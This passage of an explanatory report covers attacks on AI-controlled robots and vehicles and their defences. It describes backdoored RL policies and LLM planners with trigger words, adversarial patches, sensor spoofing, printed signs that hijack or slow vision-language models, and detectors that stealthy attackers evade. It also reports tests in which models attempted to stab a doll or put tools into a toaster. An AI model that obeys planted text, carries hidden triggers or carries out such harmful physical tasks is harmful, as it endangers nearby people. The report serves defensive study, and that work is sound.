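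The largest loss of normal performance was 11%, in the Waiter task, but the scores of the poisoned policies varied by more than that. The trigger appeared in about 1% of training steps, and the random actions took up a further 0.2% to 2.3%. In the first three tasks, the trigger was a flag added to the policy's input, which no sensor would produce. The last two tasks were more realistic because the trigger was a plus-shaped object in a depth camera's view.

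In the hardware tests, the researchers hung a foam plus sign from the ceiling as the trigger. Without the sign, the Intersection robot waited for another robot to clear the junction. With the sign in view, it drove on and hit the other robot. The Waiter robot spun left, crashed into a wall and dropped its ball. The researchers published videos and records of the robots' speeds but no success rate, so their work doesn't show how reliably the backdoor operates on hardware.

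In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured success rates on a physical TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot with a camera and lidar. They tested two of the older reward attacks, another called BadRL, which poisons only the most influential moments of training, and their own method, DGBA. The table combines their results with those of Rathbun and colleagues.

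| Attack | Atari video games | Three standard control tasks, simulated | Physical TurtleBot3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | 88.2–98.6% | 20.3–65.5% | 34.5% |
| SleeperNets | 100% | 0–7.5% | 21.3% |
| Q-Incept | 99.2–100% | Not tested | Not tested |
| BadRL | Not tested | Not tested | 57.0% |
| Daze | 97.6–99.9% | 92.4–98.5% | Not tested |
| DGBA | Not tested | Not tested | 83.5% |

The SleeperNets attack always worked in the video games but usually failed on the robot. Huang, Ye and colleagues explain that an attacker can put a printed patch on the floor in front of the camera but can't control the lidar, so the policy receives the image of the patch along with lidar readings that keep changing. They made DGBA more reliable by training the policy on many variations of the patch. They describe an attacker who can alter only a small share of the training data, but their method also uses a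 separate training objective for the altered samples, which seems to require control of the training program.

The low figures for the older attacks in the control tasks should also be read with some caution, because TrojDRL and SleeperNets were designed for policies that choose from a short list of actions. Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt them to continuous movement.

### Hidden trigger words in a robot's planner

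In *MuTRAP* (2025), Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues at Binghamton University planted backdoors in robot planners built on language models. They presented the work at the robotics conference IROS in 2026.

In this scenario, the language model runs on a central server and the attacker does not alter it. Each robot has a soft prompt, a small set of learned numbers that the system places before every instruction to adapt the model to a task such as kitchen work. The attacker either trains the soft prompt or supplies its training data. Checking the language model alone would therefore not reveal the attack.

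The researchers tested seven openly available models, all small by current standards, with no more than 8 billion parameters. With a trigger word in the instruction, attack success rates ranged from 97.3% to 100%. Without one, the plans were 99.4% to 100% free of the harmful steps. A single planner could also respond to two triggers, each producing a different harmful plan with a success rate of 99.1%.

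These rates are based on the steps in written plans, with partial credit. If the attacker wants a plan to find a knife, grab it and cut a hand, a plan with only the first two steps scores two-thirds. The rates therefore do not measure how often a robot would complete the harmful act.

In a physical demonstration, the researchers told a robot arm on a wheeled base to "serve apple herical", using the nonsense word "herical" as the trigger. The plan had the robot put a toy apple on a cutting board, pick up a toy knife and cut a toy hand. *Demo Videos of MuTRAP* shows one malicious run and one normal run on the real robot. This is enough to prove that a robot can carry out such a plan, but not to estimate how often it would.

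Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers quoted in *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn* (Patel, 2026), says the scenario is plausible because many robotics companies do not train their own language models and may turn to a third party with the expertise or computers to do so.

### Why normal test scores reveal nothing

A backdoor need not affect how well a robot does its job, which is what a normal test measures. Al Nahian and colleagues ran plans for six household tasks in a simulator, with no triggers in the instructions. For all five models, the compromised planner succeeded slightly more often on average than the clean one (for example, 70.7% of the time against 68.8%), so a buyer choosing by average score would have picked the compromised planner.

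If a backdoor's trigger never occurs in normal use, running more tests under normal conditions doesn't improve the chance of finding the backdoor.

Testers can search for the trigger if the policy has few inputs. In the server room, temperatures from 24 °C to 34 °C in steps of 0.1 and humidities from 0% to 100% in steps of 1 make 101 × 101 = 10,201 combinations. An engineer could try them all on the finished controller and would find that cooling stops at 0% humidity. But the policy in the Intersection task reads eight depth images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 56,448 numbers, which is too many to test every combination. A trigger may also look ordinary. *State Backdoor* (2026) uses a slight change to the robot's starting state, so there is no strange object for a person to notice.

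Backdoors in language-model planners may be easier to catch, because they sometimes respond to words their maker did not choose. When Al Nahian and colleagues trained one model with ten crudely chosen triggers, other out-of-place words set off the malicious plan up to 71.6% of the time. Their improved method cut this to 2.5%. Even at that rate, a tester who added random words to 200 instructions would have about a 99% chance of seeing at least one malicious plan, if each trial is independent. A buyer could easily run this test, though a backdoor with only one or two triggers may respond to fewer stray words.

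Siva Kumar and other researchers have also built a scanner that tries to reconstruct the triggers hidden in a language model. The Berkman Klein Center's *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) describes it as practical. Al Nahian and colleagues argue that such scanners will struggle when a model has many triggers, but did not test this. Anyone scanning a robot planner should scan the model together with its soft prompt.

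### What each protection stops

According to Rathbun and colleagues, no defence applies directly to a malicious simulator. Some defences look for triggers, or remove them from a policy's observations, while the policy is running. They need clean training data for comparison, which a user with a malicious simulator does not have. Earlier work by some of the same researchers also found that attackers can design triggers to evade these defences.

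Protection therefore depends mostly on controlling what goes into training and who can change it. None of these experiments measured how well the usual supply-chain practices work, but the access each attack needs indicates roughly where those practices would help.

| Practice | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance records, which show who made each item, when and how | Anonymous additions to the training data | False data from a trusted contributor |
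| Signed models | Replacement of a model file after signing | A backdoor already in the file |
| Inspection of simulator code | A simulator backdoor that a reader can recognise | A well-disguised one, and poisoned data |
| Retraining in an independent simulator | A backdoor that came from the first simulator | Poisoned data or rewards that the team uses again |
| Testing in an independent simulator | Tricks that rely on the first simulator's faults | A backdoor whose trigger the test never presents |
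| Control of update channels | An intruder's replacement of a policy or soft prompt | A poisoned update from the real supplier |
| Bill of materials for models, a list of everything that went into each one | Continued use of a component after someone finds it is malicious | A backdoor that nobody has discovered |

A digital signature is a code that the supplier computes from a file and a secret key. If anyone changes even one number in the file, the signature no longer matches. However, a signature only confirms where a file came from, so a supplier could still sign a poisoned soft prompt. Teams should also require signatures on data sets, reward programs and simulators, because someone could tamper with them before the final model exists.

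Provenance records are more useful if people also look at the data. In the attack by Huang, Chen and colleagues, the false demonstrations kept their original instructions but showed the robot doing something else, so a reviewer who read the instruction and watched the recording could spot the mismatch. If 10 of 1,000 demonstrations are false, a random sample of 100 has about a 65% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 has about a 97% chance. Once a reviewer finds one, they can use the records to find everything else from the same contributor.

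For simulators, Rathbun and colleagues recommend open-source or in-house programs whose code the team can read, though they warn that a reader can still miss tampering. Robot developers often add random noise to a simulator's images and actions so that the policy learns to cope with imperfect hardware. A malicious developer could disguise the trigger and the random actions as part of this noise. Changes to the reward are easier to catch, because the reward is a single number that the team can recalculate.

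A team could make tampering harder to disguise by turning off the simulator's noise program and writing its own. It could then check whether each command has the right effect. In the server room, the simulated temperature should always settle at 34 − *c* degrees. If the room sometimes ignores a command, or responds as if it had received a different one, the team would need to find out why. This check is harder for a walking robot because no simple formula predicts its movements.

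Retraining a backdoored model has to start from scratch. The security company VicOne reports in *How Robot AI Model Poisoning Turns Firmware Supply Chain Attacks Into Physical Safety Risks* that the BadVLA backdoor survives further fine-tuning. VicOne has a commercial interest, but the claim is plausible, since extra training on normal examples does little to change a model's response to a trigger that is absent from those examples.

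Engineers can also train a second policy in an independent simulator, give both policies the same unusual inputs, and investigate any large disagreement. At 0% humidity, for instance, one server-room controller would remove 10 kW of heat and the other none. This comparison works only if engineers try an input close to the trigger and the two simulators do not share the malicious code.

Controls on updates have to cover small files as well as large ones. In the MuTRAP scenario, a company could lock down its language model completely and still receive the backdoor in a new soft prompt. A bill of materials that lists only the language model would also miss the soft prompt. For the server-room controller, the list should include the plant records, the reward formula, the simulator and its version, the training program and its outside libraries, and the policy file. If a simulator version later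 turns out to be malicious, the team can then find every controller trained in it.

A company can also reduce the number of outsiders it has to trust by training its own soft prompts. Al Nahian and colleagues report that each of their language-model experiments could run on a single graphics processor, which many robotics companies could afford. These companies would still have to check any data they bought.

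A poisoned model from a trusted supplier could pass all of these checks, so the machine also needs limits on what it can do in operation. Examples are the 4 kW minimum for the server room and, for a robot with a language-model planner, a separate plan checker like the one *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) proposes.

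## How attackers mislead sensors and instructions in operation

A policy with a sound reward and clean training data still depends on its sensor readings, so an attacker without access to the policy may be able to steer it by changing what its camera captures. The attacker can present a pattern or false signal that makes the policy misjudge its surroundings, a written instruction that it follows, or text that takes so long to process that its decision comes too late. Unlike backdoor triggers, these attacks work on models that nobody has tampered with.

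### Printed patterns

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern, found by optimisation, that misleads a vision model when a camera sees it. The stickers on the stop sign made a classifier misidentify the sign. A vision-language-action model uses the camera image directly to control the robot's movements, so a patch can ruin a movement without making the model misidentify an object.

In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested a printed adversarial patch on a real robot arm. OpenVLA-7B, an openly available model, controlled the arm using images from an overhead camera. The researchers mounted the patch, which was 18 cm square, on a stand facing the camera. They ran each task 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it.

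| Task | Success without the patch | Success with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle into a pot | 72% | 12% |
| Move a toy tiger from one bowl to another | 58% | 8% |

The patch cut the number of successes from 36 to 6 in one task and from 29 to 4 in the other, drops far too large to be chance. The robot was not very good at either task even without the patch, so the test doesn't show how the patch would affect a more reliable robot.

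To make the patch, the attacker needs a recording of the first few seconds of the robot at work and some inside information about the model, including which parts of the image it gives most weight to. The patch draws that weight away from the object named in the instruction and pushes the arm off its smooth path. In simulation, 81.0% of tasks failed when the attacker had seen 30 camera frames, compared with 58.7% for 10 frames. Short tasks with tightly constrained movements were harder to disrupt, because the arm could correct small errors before they grew.

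Later attacks require less knowledge of the model's internals. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) made patches that look like ordinary pictures, so a person glancing at the workspace may not notice them. They made some of these patches using only the movements the model output in response to images and instructions they sent it. In simulation, OpenVLA failed 86.0% of its tasks with these patches, compared with 100% with patches made using full knowledge of the model. They also report repeatable effects on a real arm.

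These rates include tasks that the robot would have failed anyway. In the tests by Han and colleagues, the rate was 23.5% with no patch and 39.5% with an unaltered picture in view, so an unfamiliar object alone raises the rate somewhat. On the real arm, Wang, Han and colleagues compared their patch only with no patch. Some of the drop from 72% to 12% may therefore come from having a strange square object in view, though probably not most of it.

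Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, put an adversarial texture on a small ball that they could leave anywhere in the workspace. They designed this one texture to work against two models, Pi0 and RDT, using only the models' outputs. Over 13 simulated tasks, it reduced average success by 31.2% to 39.9%, and they report that 81% to 82% of the effect carried over to a real two-armed robot. Optimising the texture took about a week on one graphics processor, but the attacker has to do it only once.

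Keeping the model's weights secret therefore gives limited protection, because an attacker who can buy the same robot can observe its outputs. Controlling what people can leave in the camera's view probably helps more, just as it helps to control who can reach the thermometer in the server room.

### False distances

Some attacks leave the identity of an object alone and change how far away it seems. Many robots and cars measure distance with a stereo camera, which is a pair of cameras side by side. Software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted from one to the other. Near objects shift more than distant ones:

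distance = *f* × *B* / *s*,

where *B* is the gap between the cameras, *f* is their focal length in pixels and *s* is the shift in pixels.

Suppose the cameras are 0.12 m apart and have a focal length of 1,000 pixels. The back of a van 20 m ahead then shifts by 6 pixels between the two images. If the van has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, the software may match a stripe in one image with its neighbour in the other. It would then measure a shift of 10 pixels and place the van at 12 m, or measure 2 pixels and place it at 60 m.

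Researchers led by Sara Rampazzi projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, according to University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). Autonomous-driving software in the vehicle behind estimated that part of the one in front was closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The researchers found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and learned models, so an attacker needs very little knowledge of the software. The attacker does need a way to put a pattern in view, but a small patch can be enough.

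The university's account gives no error rates, so it shows that the effect is possible on a real vehicle but not how often it would occur on a road. Rampazzi points out that an ordinary striped fence can cause the same mistake, so manufacturers have a reason to fix it even if they don't expect sabotage. Her team changed the conventional software to recognise repeated patterns and avoid choosing a wrong match, and modified the learned models to respond differently to such patterns. It tested both changes in simulation and on a real vehicle.

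Lidar times how long a laser pulse takes to return, so an attacker can create a phantom obstacle by shining a laser at the sensor to imitate an echo. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and vehicles, cites work by Cao and colleagues in which carefully chosen false echoes changed a car's driving decisions. Sun and colleagues later attacked lidar systems without knowing their inner workings, and found the same weakness across different designs. The attacker needs special equipment and a line of sight to the sensor, so this attack is harder than leaving a printed sheet on a table.

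Attackers can also distort a machine's estimate of its position. *From bits to atoms* lists false satellite signals, altered landmarks and corrupted maps, any of which can make a machine drift off course or plan a route through a dangerous area. An attacker can also jam a sensor by drowning out the true signal. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), which reviews more than 500 papers, treats jamming and spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals) as threats to every type of sensor a robot uses. Jamming is usually easier to notice because a sensor that returns nothing looks broken, whereas a spoofed sensor still returns plausible readings. Comparing those readings with another sensor's can expose some spoofing.

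### Text that a robot obeys

A vision-language model may not distinguish text in an image from its operator's instructions. In a physical prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text in the camera's view that the model follows as an instruction.

Text can do harm even when it isn't a command. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) studied a simulated household robot that finds objects with CLIP, a model that matches pictures to words. CLIP represents both in the same way, so a printed word can outweigh the appearance of the object it is stuck to. Earlier researchers had measured this effect in still images and navigation tasks.

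In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used signs that read as commands to attack robots. Their method chooses the wording first and then adjusts the sign's appearance. The attacker must know roughly what the robot's job is and be able to query the model and put up a sign, but does not need the model's weights. They attacked GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, and InternVL, an openly available one.

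The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* gives the example of a driving model that normally brakes for pedestrians on a crossing but chose to turn left towards them because a sign in view read "Turn left". The model still recognised the pedestrians, so better cameras or a better object detector would not have prevented the error, which came when the model decided what to do.

The table gives attack success rates for the tasks. The simulated results come from The Decoder and MotorBox, and the figure for the physical robot from DCOD's *Pirater une voiture autonome par injection de prompt visuel* (2026).

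| Task | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Drone chooses a roof for an emergency landing | 68.1% |
| The same task with the drone flying in a simulator | 92% |
| Car makes a driving decision | 81.8% |
| Drone follows an object from the air | 95.5% |
| Physical robot | Over 87% |

The physical robot was a small car in a university building. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) reports that the signs worked in good and bad lighting. DCOD adds that the attack works in rain, but that claim deserves some doubt because the university lists heavy rain among the conditions the team still planned to study.

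According to MotorBox, signs in Chinese, Spanish and mixed languages worked about as well as English ones, so a filter that looks for suspicious English phrases would miss many of them. The sign's appearance mattered more than its language, though the researchers could not fully explain why. A robot that ignored a few plain signs is therefore not necessarily safe.

Four researchers at the Singapore University of Technology and Design tried printed sheets on a robot arm with a camera. Their study of August 2026 covers 5,670 trials with three vision-language models, one each from OpenAI and Google and an open-weight model from Alibaba. Arab 48's *ثغرات في ذكاء الروبوتات* (2026) describes four kinds of text:

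- ordinary signs
- a new definition of the robot's task
- a message that claims to come from someone in authority
- a direct contradiction of the operator's instruction

The models differed in how easily the sheets misled them. Some sheets written to claim authority or contradict the operator had high success rates. This suggests that a model needs a firm rule about whose instructions to follow, since anyone who can print a sheet and briefly get near the robot can claim any authority.

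Designers can't tell a delivery robot or a car to ignore all writing, because the robot has to read door numbers and the car has to obey road signs. But they can limit what the writing can change. For example, a door number might be allowed to determine where the robot stops, but not whether it may drive through a group of people.

### Text that wastes time

A decision that is correct but late can be as dangerous as a wrong one. Some models reason in writing before they answer, so the robot waits longer when they write more. Researchers at Michigan Technological University found that a sign can make these models write much more than usual.

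Help Net Security's *An AI overthinking attack can tie a robot up* describes an attack that uses readable text on a sign to make a robot overthink. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's weights or hidden instructions. Random paragraphs had almost no effect, and most texts that slow down chatbots did nothing when printed on signs, so the researchers had to search for texts that worked on robots, using their own model to test candidates.

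Gemma3, which is closely related to the model used in that search, became nearly seven times slower. Kimi-VL and Qwen3-VL, which are less closely related, became about 1.5 to 3.5 times slower. The lower figures are a better guide to how much an outsider could slow an unfamiliar robot.

The researchers then fixed a camera to a small robot and placed an A3 sheet with one of their texts in front of it. One model took nearly five times as long as normal to respond, and the others took about twice as long. The robot stood still throughout, so the test is good evidence that the text can cause delays with a real camera, but not that it can cause an accident.

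The effect of the delay depends on how fast the machine is moving. Suppose a delivery robot travels at 1 metre per second and its model normally takes 2 seconds to decide. If a person steps out, the robot covers 2 metres before it can respond. If the decision takes five times as long, it covers 10 metres.

Engineers can remedy this fairly easily by limiting how much the model writes and setting a strict time limit. When time runs out, a fallback controller, which is simple and well understood, takes over from the learned one. In the example, a limit of 3 seconds would keep the distance to 3 metres. But the attacker can still make the robot hit the limit repeatedly, so the sign could stop a warehouse from working even if nobody gets hurt.

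### Robots that misjudge and robots that don't refuse

When a robot follows a dangerous instruction, it may have failed to detect the danger, or it may have detected it and gone ahead. The first problem calls for better or more sensors, and the second for changes to the model or to the limits placed on it.

Robocurve, an American company that tests robots, published an experiment in November 2026 that helps separate the two. It connected five advanced models, two from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and one from Google, to a pair of robot arms with three low-resolution cameras. According to Arab 48, the company gave the models five dangerous jobs, such as stabbing a baby doll, pouring water into a toaster and mixing two hazardous chemicals. Each model tried each job 12 times in each of three visual conditions, for 900 trials in total, according to ASCII's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする？* (2026).

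| What the model saw | Attempts in 300 trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The real scene | 81 | 27% |
| A blurred version | 263 | 88% |
| A version with the danger disguised | 291 | 97% |

Most of the 81 attempts with clear images are failures to refuse. A few may be recognition errors because the cameras were poor, but Arab 48 reports that the models could identify the objects.

In the disguised version, the researchers edited the video so that the doll looked like an apple, the toaster looked like a pot and the chemicals had the labels of ordinary drinks. The instruction in the doll task was to stab the object on the table, which would be harmless if the object were an apple. Most of the rise from 27% to 97% therefore happened because the model misidentified the objects. Training it to refuse more often would not help much here, because its response was appropriate for what the video showed.

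The blurred images are harder to classify. The blur kept the model from recognising the danger, but the model could have stopped because it could not identify what was in front of it. Designers could require a robot to identify an object before it uses a knife or pours a liquid, which would help with blur but not with a convincing disguise.

These attacks also require different access. To disguise a doll as an apple in the video, an attacker has to intercept the video between the camera and the model, for example by breaking into the robot's network. Blur might require only grease on the lens, and a lens can get dirty without an attacker.

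An earlier Robocurve test, published in September, used only real images. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* names the models as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Ai2's MolmoAct2. The 97% in that title comes from the September test, not the disguised images. Claude refused to stab the doll in all 20 trials, while GPT-6 Astra never refused that task for safety reasons. In the other four tasks, which included putting a screwdriver into a toaster, the two models went ahead in 158 of 160 trials.

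These results show how unreliable refusal is. In September the models attempted nearly every task that didn't involve the doll, but in November a slightly different set of models, tested on slightly different tasks, made attempts in only 27% of trials with clear images. Neither figure is a general rate of refusal. Tom's Hardware notes that the doll task was the only one to name a violent act and the only one with a human-like target, so the test cannot show which of these differences led Claude to refuse.

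An attempt also does not always cause an accident. Of the tasks they attempted in September, Claude completed 34 of 80 and GPT-6 Astra completed 60 of 97. MolmoAct2 completed 6 of 71 because it lacked skill, not because it was cautious. A robot may look safe because it is clumsy, and it becomes less clumsy as its model improves.

### Whether the attacks work on products

In most of these tests, researchers connected research or general-purpose models to machines. Commercial products differ from these setups in ways that can weaken or strengthen an attack. The best evidence on products is still the study by Wang, Xie and colleagues, in which published sign-hiding attacks mostly failed on commercial cars.

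Some arithmetic shows how much a car's memory of detected signs could matter. Suppose a car gets 20 chances to recognise a sign as it approaches, and an attack hides the sign from it 90% of the time. If the chances are independent, the attack succeeds every time with a probability of

0.9²⁰ = 0.12,

or 12%. An attack that looks very strong on single images would fail in seven approaches out of eight. Successive video frames resemble each other, so the true figure would be higher than 12%, but memory would still work in the driver's favour.

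A car's memory of the signs it has detected helps it resist attacks that hide real signs, but makes it more vulnerable to fake ones. A fake sign that fools the car in only 10% of images has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of fooling it at least once in 20 images, and the car then remembers the false sign. A manufacturer therefore can't treat good results against hidden signs as evidence that the car resists fake ones.

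The results for text carry over to cars even less directly. MotorBox points out that the CHAI attack worked on general-purpose models, while cars now on sale in Europe use more specialised vision systems and require constant supervision by a driver. A sign that reads "Turn left" will not affect a system that recognises only a fixed list of road signs. The concern is with future cars that rely more on large general models.

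Robots that already run on such models are more exposed. A company that builds a product on a commercial model can't assume that the model's secret weights will keep attackers out. *Laundering AI Authority* found that images altered to mislead openly available CLIP models also misled GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2. However, the study used image files, and the same alterations may fail when they are printed, seen from a distance or poorly lit.

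The risk seems greatest for a robot that runs a general model, works where strangers can place things in its view, and acts on single images with no memory or independent check. The risk is much lower for a specialised system that combines many observations. A buyer should ask for tests of the complete product, including attacks that add false objects as well as those that hide real ones.

### Training against attacks and proving that they fail

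Engineers can make a model itself harder to mislead. An attacker, as described earlier, searches the set *D* for the disturbance *d* that maximises the harm *H*(*P*, *d*). Adversarial training searches for the policy *P* that makes this worst case as mild as possible:

find the *P* that minimises the largest *H*(*P*, *d*) over all *d* in *D*.

In practice, the training program repeatedly searches for disturbances that mislead the current model, then trains the model to respond correctly to them. The resulting model resists the attacks the program found, which is useful, but the program can't try every disturbance, so there is no guarantee that the model will resist the attacks it missed.

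Suppose the engineers use adversarial training to make the controller in the original server room keep the temperature at or below 30 °C even if someone makes the thermometer read up to 7 degrees low. A cold pack on the thermometer can produce the same reading as a cool room, so the controller has to aim for a reading of 23 °C instead of 24 °C, even when nobody is tampering with the thermometer.

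| Thermometer | Reading | True temperature | Heat removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 23 °C | 23 °C | 11 kW |
| 7 degrees low | 23 °C | 30 °C | 4 kW |
| 10 degrees low | 23 °C | 33 °C | 1 kW |

The controller now barely withstands the cold pack it was trained against, and it uses an extra kilowatt of cooling on every normal day. It still fails against a colder pack. Vision models have the same trade-off, as adversarial training often makes them slightly worse on ordinary images. The choice of *D* matters as much as the training, because a model trained to resist faint changes across a whole image may still be fooled by a bold patch in one corner or by a written sign.

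Certified robustness goes further, because it gives a mathematical proof that no disturbance in *D* can change the model's answer. For the server room, the proof can be done by hand. If the reading is 23 °C and the error is at most 7 degrees, the true temperature can't exceed 30 °C. A proof is harder for a large neural network, but engineers can structure the network's computation to make one possible.

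One way to limit the effect of an adversarial patch is to have the network classify narrow strips of the image separately and count each result as one vote. If the image is 100 pixels wide and a 10-pixel-wide strip starts at each pixel column, wrapping round at the edge, there are 100 votes. A patch 15 pixels wide can overlap at most 15 + 10 − 1 = 24 strips, so it can change at most 24 votes.

| Votes without a patch | Worst result with a patch 15 pixels wide | Proof that the answer holds? |
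|---|---|---|
| 80 stop, 20 speed limit | 56 stop, 44 speed limit | Yes |
| 70 stop, 30 speed limit | 46 stop, 54 speed limit | No |

In the case with 80 votes, the answer stays "stop" whatever the attacker prints on the patch. With a patch 30 pixels wide, the attacker could change 39 votes and the proof would fail. Each strip shows only a small part of the sign, so the network makes more mistakes on ordinary images. The network also has to run 100 times before the car can act.

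A robustness certificate guarantees that a network's output won't change under a defined set of disturbances, even if that output is wrong. A network that misreads an untouched stop sign can be certified to keep misreading it when someone adds a patch. The guarantee doesn't extend to other disturbances, so a certificate for patches gives no protection against a false lidar echo. A certificate against small printed objects is also unsuitable for a robot that must obey small printed warnings, because it guarantees that the robot's behaviour won't change when one appears.

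### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Engineers often try to weaken an adversarial patch by processing the camera image before it reaches the model. Wang, Han and colleagues tested two such methods in simulation. Without any defence, 81.0% of tasks failed, compared with 79.2% with image compression and 80.2% with blurring. Han and colleagues likewise report that their patches remained effective after common changes to the image.

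These defences did badly even though Wang, Han and colleagues did not redesign the patch to get past them. An attacker who knows that the robot blurs its images can include the same blur in the search and look for a pattern that works after blurring. If *G* is the defence, the attacker's problem becomes:

find the *d* in *D* that maximises *H*(*P*, *G*(*d*)).

A test that uses only old patches measures how well the defence works against an attacker who doesn't know about it. That ignorance is a poor assumption for a product that thousands of people can buy and take apart.

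A system that uses the median of three thermometers will pass a test in which a cold pack chills one of them, but an attacker who knows how the median works can distort the reading by chilling two.

Testers should get a full description of the defence, enough time to design an attack around it, and permission to change their approach when an attack fails. If they still can't break the defence, that is decent evidence that it works, though a more inventive attacker may succeed. Adversarially trained models need this testing most, because their training used attacks found against earlier versions of the model, and nobody knows what a new search will find.

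Where possible, engineers should prefer defences that work without predicting what the attacker will do. Help Net Security suggests a monitor that reads the beginning of a model's reasoning and stops the model if the reasoning seems likely to run too long. An attacker who knows about the monitor could look for a sign that lets the model start normally but delays it later. A strict time limit would still work against such a sign, because it cuts the model off after 3 seconds regardless of the text on the sign.

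## Checking readings and limiting commands while the system runs

Some defences against false readings and dangerous commands work whatever the cause. Engineers can check each reading against other evidence and block any command that would put the machine in a state it cannot recover from.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends such limits in addition to testing and mathematical verification, because no work done before deployment can guarantee that a machine will meet only the situations its designers expected.

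### Comparing sensors with each other

The simplest check compares sensors that should agree. If one thermometer in the server room reads 17 °C while two others read 24 °C, a program can raise an alarm and ignore the low reading. The median in the repaired reward already ignores that reading but raises no alarm, so nobody would know to look for the cold pack.

Such comparisons work well against random faults, because two good thermometers rarely go wrong in the same way at the same time, but an attacker can make them do so. *Physics, Cyber-systems & Machine Learning*, a response by Mertoguno, Briskin and colleagues to a September 2024 US government request for advice on resilient physical systems, calls this a common-mode failure and notes that traditional redundancy cannot deal with it effectively. Varied components help only if they differ in a way that matters to the attack. Cold air would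 chill a second brand of thermometer just as much as the first, but it would not affect an instrument that measures something other than temperature.

### Comparing readings with physics

Instruments that measure different quantities can still check each other, because physical laws connect what they measure. Giraldo, Urbina and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Physics-Based Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, review monitors that model how a plant's readings should develop and look for departures, which may reveal a false reading or a false command. The departure is called the residual:

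residual = measured value − predicted value.

The server room settles at 34 − *c* degrees when the unit removes *c* kilowatts. If the thermometer reports a steady 24 °C, the unit should therefore be removing 34 − 24 = 10 kW. If a heat meter on the unit shows only 3 kW, the residual is 3 − 10 = −7 kW, and at least one of the two readings is probably wrong.

Instruments are noisy, so the alarm needs a threshold. Suppose it sounds when the residual exceeds 2 kW in either direction. If the thermometer reads *d* degrees low, the predicted cooling is *d* kilowatts too high and the residual is −*d*. An attacker can therefore hide at most 2 degrees of warming. In each row of the table, the controller holds the reported temperature at 24 °C.

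| Thermometer error | True temperature | Heat removed | Residual | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 °C | 10 kW | 0 kW | No |
| 2 degrees low | 26 °C | 8 kW | −2 kW | No |
| 3 degrees low | 27 °C | 7 kW | −3 kW | Yes |
| 7 degrees low | 31 °C | 3 kW | −7 kW | Yes |

The worst hidden case leaves the room four degrees below the point of damage, so a fairly loose threshold is enough here.

All of this depends on trustworthy readings from the heat meter. An attacker who makes the thermometer read 24 °C and the meter read 10 kW produces a residual of zero whatever the true temperature is. Neither the controller nor the attacker must therefore be able to tamper with the meter or its readings, so the readings must not travel over the same unprotected network as the thermometer's.

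The prediction also assumes that the equipment gives off 10 kW. If idle servers give off only 3 kW at night, a controller that is working correctly, removing 3 kW and holding the room at 24 °C, would set off the alarm. The engineers can avoid this by measuring the electricity the servers use, nearly all of which becomes heat. An error in the assumed load can also let an attacker falsify the temperature reading by a larger amount without being detected. If the servers give off 11 kW while the model assumes 10, the attacker can make the thermometer read 3 degrees low before the alarm sounds.

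### Attackers who stay below the threshold

Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, tested residual checks on a room-sized water treatment plant. One stage of the plant keeps the water's pH close to 7 by switching an acid pump on and off. They compared two kinds of alarm. A stateless test looks at each residual separately, as the 2 kW threshold does. A stateful test also takes account of earlier residuals, so a small error counts if it persists. Their version, called CUSUM, updates a running total *S* with each new residual *r*:

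new *S* = max(0, *S* + |*r*| − δ).

The allowance δ is large enough that *S* stays near zero in normal operation, and the alarm sounds when *S* passes a threshold.

In the first attack, the researchers faked a high pH reading so that the pump kept adding acid. Both tests detected it. In the second, the pump stayed on after commands to switch off but reported that it had switched off, and only the stateful test detected this.

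Neither attack was designed to avoid detection. Urbina and colleagues then assumed a much stronger attacker, who knows the physical model, the test and the alarm threshold, and always stays just below that threshold. The detection rate against such an attacker is zero by definition, so it can't be used to compare detectors. They instead measured how much damage the attacker could do in a given time and weighed this against the average time between false alarms.

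In one experiment, the attacker tried to make a water tank overflow by reporting that the level was rising more slowly than it was. The plant closes the inlet when the reported level reaches 0.8 m, and the tank overflows at 1.1 m, so the attacker had to hide 0.3 m of water. With the stateless test, undetected attacks could spill a large amount of water unless the threshold was so low that false alarms became frequent. The stateful test prevented spills at a setting that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes on average.

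Urbina and colleagues consider that rate tolerable. At that rate, one tank would produce more than eight false alarms a day, which would be a heavy burden in a plant with many tanks. The estimate is also rough, because eight hours of normal operation would have produced only about three false alarms at that setting.

The quality of the physical model also mattered. In the pH stage, a pH below 5 damages the plant's filter membranes. An undetected attacker needed more than five minutes to lower the pH that far against the best model, but less than three against the two simpler ones. No model could stop the attacker indefinitely, so this kind of detector mainly gives the operators more time.

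In the tank, the attacker can hide a larger error the longer the attack lasts, because each prediction starts from the last reported level, which is already false, and small errors add up. In the server room, heat escapes through the walls, so the steady temperature depends on how much heat is removed, and the hidden error stays at 2 degrees however long the attack lasts. An engineer who can choose what to compare should look for a relationship like the one between temperature and heat removed, which limits the total error and not just how fast it grows.

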